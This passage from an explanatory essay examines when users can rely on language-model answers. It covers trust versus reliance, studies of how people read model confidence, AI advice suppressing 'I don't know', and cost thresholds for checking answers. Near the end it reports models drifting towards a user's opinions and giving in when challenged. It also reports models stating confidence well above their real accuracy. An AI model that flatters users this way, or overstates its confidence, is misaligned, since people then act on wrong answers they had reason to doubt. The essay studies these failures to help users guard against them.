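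The third step tests whether the model's own judgement has changed. It needs comparison conversations of the same length, some on unrelated subjects and some that begin with a one-line instruction to be humble, because length and instructions also have effects. To test the idea of epistemic safety, the researchers would add four more versions, one for each combination of reassurance or no reassurance and audit or no audit.

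| Result on the fresh questions | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|
| No improvement, although the disputed answers got better | The arguments supplied the knowledge |
| Lower confidence, but no better at separating right answers from wrong ones | The model became more cautious in general |
| The same improvement after a one-line instruction | The exchange added nothing to the instruction |
| Better separation of right from wrong answers than in any comparison conversation | Questioning improved the model's judgement for at least the rest of the conversation |

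Only the last result would support the claim that virtues appear under questioning. Changing the questioner before the fresh questions would then help show whether the improvement belongs to the model or depends on the original questioner.

The new conversation in the fourth step is mainly a check on the experiment. With fixed weights and no memory, the model should do just as well there as a copy that nobody had questioned. If it does better, the researchers should look for a leak, such as saved notes, easier questions or a new version of the model. A conversation could change the weights only if the developer later trained the model on it, and the effect would depend on what that training rewarded.

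## When to rely on a model's answer

A well-calibrated confidence figure would help users decide whether to act on a model's answer, check it or ignore it, because they would know how likely it is to be wrong. Most models' figures are too high, so for now they are best used to decide which answers to check first. Experiments suggest that many users overestimate how often models are right, and that having a model's answer at hand makes them less willing to say "I don't know".

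### Reliance and trust

To rely on a thing is to expect it to work and to plan accordingly. A cook relies on an oven thermometer, and if it is ten degrees off, she buys another. A patient who trusts her pharmacist about a dose expects him to get it right, to take care over it, and to answer for it if it is wrong, and she can fairly resent it if he was guessing. Bell (2026) notes in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* that philosophers disagree about the nature of trust but often think that, unlike mere reliance, it holds only between persons.

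Calibration can justify reliance. Suppose a model has answered hundreds of tax questions with 90% confidence and got 90% of them right. An accountant has good reason to rely on its next answer of that kind if a one-in-ten risk of error is acceptable. But the record doesn't show that the model takes responsibility for its answers, so it can't justify the kind of trust the patient has in her pharmacist. The accountant can still trust people, such as a colleague who has checked the figures.

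Chatbots make it easy to confuse reliance with trust. In *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*, Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues call a chatbot a "quasi-other", the philosopher Don Ihde's term for something people experience as more than an object but less than an animal or a person. Chatbots use the word "I", take follow-up questions and pause before replying, as if to think. Heersmink and colleagues argue that this can lead some users to trust the answers too much. In March 2023, one of the researchers asked Google Search and ChatGPT for the date of the Mona Lisa. Google gave 1503, which is right, and ChatGPT gave 1802. A user who thought of ChatGPT as an instrument might have wondered how often it gets dates wrong, which she can't judge from its conversational manner.

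### Can a model give testimony?

People learn much of what they know from testimony, that is, from what others tell them. According to Bell, most philosophical accounts hold that a speaker testifies only if she intends to communicate something. He presumes that current models have no intentions, though he acknowledges that some philosophers disagree. If he is right, a model's output only looks like testimony.

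Whether a model's answer counts as testimony affects how much evidence a user needs before believing it. Some philosophers think testimony is a basic source of justification, so we may believe a stranger who tells us the time without knowing anything about her reliability. Others think we need independent grounds, such as experience of how often strangers are right about the time. If a model does not testify, then even on the first view we may not believe it by default, so both views require evidence of its reliability.

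Some philosophers would rather revise the concepts of authority and testimony. Rico Hauswald, who defended the idea of reliable "bullshit machines", proposes an account of epistemic authority that can include AI systems as well as human experts. Ori Freiman has introduced a separate category of "AI-testimony". Bell objects that new definitions do little to settle practical questions, such as when to defer to a system or which of two conflicting systems to believe. He suggests reasoning about a model as if it were a human testifier, as scientists do when they use one system as an analogy for another.

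The analogy between a model and a specialist holds only where the two are alike in ways that affect whether to trust them. A good record is a reason to defer to a specialist, and it can be a reason to defer to a model. But another reason to believe a specialist is that she fears losing her licence, and a model has no comparable fear.

*The Epistemic Limits of Large Language Models*, a philosophy thesis, concludes that models can be credible experts in limited circumstances but never credible standard testifiers. The thesis acknowledges that these conclusions are in tension, since we usually think of an expert as an especially good testifier. The tension eases if expertise can rest on a track record, while ordinary testimony also depends on the speaker's good faith. On that reading, the thesis supports relying on a model within a tested field but not trusting it, which fits what calibration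 can justify.

Philosophers also disagree about how to use an expert's judgement. Some think we should weigh it alongside our own evidence, while others think it should replace our own reasoning entirely. Replacement makes sense if the source is much more reliable than we are on that kind of question, but a user can't judge a model's reliability by how fluent its answer is.

### How people read a model's confidence

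Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much of a model's uncertainty reaches users. They calculated each model's confidence from its token probabilities. They then showed participants the model's answer and its usual explanation, without the confidence figure, and asked them to estimate the chance that the answer was right. The study used GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, which are all now old.

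The models' own confidence distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78. The participants' estimates reached only 0.59 to 0.60, not far above chance. So the models' confidence helped indicate which answers to doubt, but their explanations conveyed little of this information. On the multiple-choice questions, the participants also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy.

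In a second experiment, the researchers varied the wording and length of the explanations. People were less confident in an answer that began "I am not sure". Longer explanations made them more confident but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when the model gave only its answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure".

Steyvers and colleagues then picked out the ratings in which the wording happened to match the model's actual confidence. People's estimates in these cases were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. This only simulates a model that words its confidence accurately, but it suggests that a simple change in wording could help. The matched wording did not make people's own answers to the questions more accurate, because they lacked the knowledge to improve on the model.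 When people overrode the model in the multiple-choice experiments, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. A warning that the model is unsure is much more useful to someone who can consult another source.

People may also assume a machine is confident when it has not expressed any confidence. *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026) reports seven experiments. In most of them, participants watched an agent decide which of two noisy images contained a faint striped pattern, and judged how confident the agent was. The researchers described the agent as either another person or an artificial system, but generated its accuracy and response times in the same way. Participants consistently judged the artificial agent to be more confident. The difference also appeared with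 general knowledge questions, and was smaller for recognising emotions.

In the last experiment, Colombatto and Fleming manipulated participants' beliefs about the agents' abilities and found that these beliefs help cause the illusion. The effect may differ in size for chatbots, which the experiment did not test. Still, a developer can't assume that users will treat an answer with no stated confidence as neutral.

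#### Confidence labels and sources

Printing a model's confidence beside its answer may not help users decide when to rely on it, because people disagree about what the figure means. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight young AI users in the United States. Some thought a percentage was the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant that the system had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several switched between meanings during the interview. Even a perfectly calibrated "85% confident" could therefore mislead people.

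The researchers also ran an experiment with 5,151 American adults who use AI. Each saw a screenshot of one exchange about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The answer was either right or wrong, and one of the wrong answers gave a starting dose five times too high. Each answer came with a confidence label or percentage, sources alone, sources plus confident or doubtful wording, or none of these.

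These indicators had small effects on first impressions. On a five-point scale of perceived accuracy, answers marked high-confidence averaged 3.77 and those marked low-confidence averaged 3.62. Once participants learned whether the answer was right, the differences in trust between the types of indicator disappeared. This is unsurprising, since participants no longer needed an indicator to judge the answer.

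The weak first effect is the more worrying result, because a warning has to work before the user knows the truth. But each person saw only one static example and had no decision to make, so the experiment can't show whether people would learn to use a reliable indicator over time.

Trust also fell more after participants had seen a high-confidence indicator than after a low-confidence one. Warren and colleagues therefore suggest that cautious confidence figures may be preferable. Deliberately low figures might protect a company's reputation, but they would also make users check answers that don't need checking.

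### When an answer replaces "I don't know"

A user's judgement also includes knowing when not to answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36% of the time, and people who could consult a model declined 6% of the time. In a replication, the figures were 44% and 3%.

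The researchers chose the questions because the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got them wrong. Newer models were often right on all but the hardest ones. The experiments therefore show how people behave when a model's advice is bad, but they don't show that AI makes people less accurate in ordinary use.

The table gives the results of the last three experiments. In the "paid" rows, participants gained ten cents for each right answer, lost ten for each wrong one, and lost nothing for declining. In the first two of these experiments participants could ask for the advice, and in the third it appeared automatically.

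| Experiment | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Right, no AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on request, unpaid | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Advice on request, paid | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Repeat with reminders, unpaid | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Repeat with reminders, paid | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Automatic advice, unpaid | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Automatic advice, paid | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

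Across the three unpaid comparisons combined, accuracy was 27.5% without AI and 9.2% with it, so some people must have given up answers they would otherwise have got right. In the one experiment that measured confidence, unpaid participants reported average confidence of 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it.

Payment made people more careful. They asked for advice less often when it was on request, and they got more questions right when AI was available. But the rates in the table imply that paid participants lost 36 to 39 cents over the six questions with AI and 3 to 8 cents without it, when they could have declined every question and lost nothing.

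Marcoccia and colleagues argue that because the advice was usually wrong, participants' deference can't have been sensible delegation. This seems too strong, because the participants didn't know how the researchers had picked the questions, and someone whose chatbot is usually right has some reason to expect it to be right again. Their mistake was to apply a general impression of AI to a kind of question that this model usually got wrong. Nobody has tested whether refusals to answer would fall as much if the advice were usually right. In that case, answering more often could be an improvement.

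People usually move only about a third of the way towards a human adviser's opinion. Capraro told IBM Think that his participants seemed instead to be "outsourcing the judgment altogether". They behaved as though the model's view should replace their own, without evidence that the model was an expert on films.

### When a check is worth its cost

How confident a user needs to be depends on what an error would cost and how easily she can check. Let $p$ be the chance that an answer is right, $L$ the cost of acting on a wrong answer and $c$ the cost of a check. Suppose for now that a check always reveals an error in time to avoid the harm. Acting without a check then costs $(1-p)L$ on average, so a check is worthwhile when

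$$(1-p)L>c,\qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad p<1-\frac{c}{L}$$

Suppose an error means a loss of 20 and a check means a loss of 1. The user should then check any answer that is less than 95% likely to be right. If the model states 98% confidence, the expected loss from not checking is $0.02\times20=0.4$, so a user who believes it will not check. If such answers are right only 82% of the time, the expected loss is $0.18\times20=3.6$ and she should check. On the financial documents, GPT-5.6 Sol's stated confidence was close to 98% and its accuracy was close to 82%.

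The same overconfidence would not change her decision if an error were 4 times as bad as having to check, because both figures are above the resulting 75% threshold. It also would not change her decision if an error were 100 times as bad, because both figures are below the resulting 99% threshold. Miscalibration leads to a wrong decision about checking only when the threshold lies between the stated figure and the true one.

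Real checks miss some errors. If a check catches a share $d$ of them, the condition becomes $d(1-p)L>c$. With the same costs and a true accuracy of 82%, the check must catch at least 28% of errors to be worthwhile.

Asking the model to reconsider is an even weaker check, because it may also make right answers wrong. If a model with 82% accuracy fixes half of its errors and spoils a tenth of its right answers, it fixes nine answers in a hundred and spoils about eight. A user who accepts every revision therefore saves only $20(0.09-0.082)=0.16$ per answer, less than the cost of the check.

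Sometimes a user can't check an answer and has to either act on it or ignore it. A model faces the same choice when deciding whether to abstain. If acting on a right answer brings a benefit of 5 and acting on a wrong one causes a harm of 20, acting is worthwhile only if the answer is more than 80% likely to be right.

### Using confidence in practice

Most of the models tested were better at ranking their answers by confidence than at calibrating that confidence, so it makes sense to use confidence to rank answers before treating it as a probability. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) finds that people can make better decisions with an AI whose confidence separates right advice from wrong. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 18 of them wrong, and the user has time to check 40. Checking 40 at random would catch about seven errors. Checking the 40 with the lowest confidence might catch 13, if the model's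 AUROC is about 0.7.

But she can't tell from the ranking when to stop checking. In this example, five of the remaining 60 answers are wrong, an error rate of about 8%. With the costs used above, each remaining answer has an expected loss of about 1.7, so she should keep checking if she has time. To know this, she needs a realistic estimate of the answers' accuracy, and the model's own estimate may be unrealistic.

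She can estimate the model's accuracy by grading a sample of its answers to her own kind of question. If 41 out of 50 are right, the true rate is probably between 69% and 90%. That whole range is below the 95% threshold, so 50 answers are enough to show that she should keep checking. To be reasonably sure that accuracy was above 95% and she could stop, she would need about 60 graded answers, even if all of them were right. The sample has to match the work, since good results on reading charts are weak evidence that the model can find the right clause in a contract. She also needs a new sample for each new version of the model.

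A quicker test is to ask the question again in a fresh conversation, with memory switched off and no mention of the first answer. In the original conversation, the user's opinions can sway the model towards agreeing with them, and the model tends to be overconfident in the answer it has already given. If the two answers conflict, at least one is wrong and the user should look further. Agreement is weaker evidence, and its value depends on the model. In Jacomy and Borra's birth-date experiment, answers in perfect agreement were usually right when they came from GPT-4 but usually wrong when they came from Falcon.

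If a model changes its answer only after the user objects, she should treat its agreement as no evidence that she is right. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the first answer was wrong change by the factor

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{gives in}\mid\text{first answer wrong})}{\Pr(\text{gives in}\mid\text{first answer right})}$$

If a model changes its answer when challenged 60% of the time, whether its first answer was right or wrong, the change doesn't affect the odds that the first answer was right. Users rarely know these two rates. But if the model also gives a reason, such as a section of the tax code, they can look it up and judge the answer by what they find.

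Outside checks are preferable because they don't depend on the model's estimate of its own accuracy. A programmer can run the code, and a patient can compare a dose with the official leaflet or ask a pharmacist. In a survey of 1,000 American AI users by Warren and colleagues, the most common ways to verify an answer included looking for more information online and reviewing the AI's sources, while asking the AI for a confidence rating was among the least common.

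A list of sources helps only if someone reads them, and some of the interviewees admitted that they might not bother when in a hurry. Another had followed links to websites that didn't exist. Interviewees liked designs that put the relevant excerpt from the source next to the answer, which makes checking easier. If this cut the effort of a check from 1 to 0.2 in the earlier example, the threshold for relying on an answer without checking it would rise from 95% to 99%, so even an answer that really was 98% likely to be right would be worth checking.
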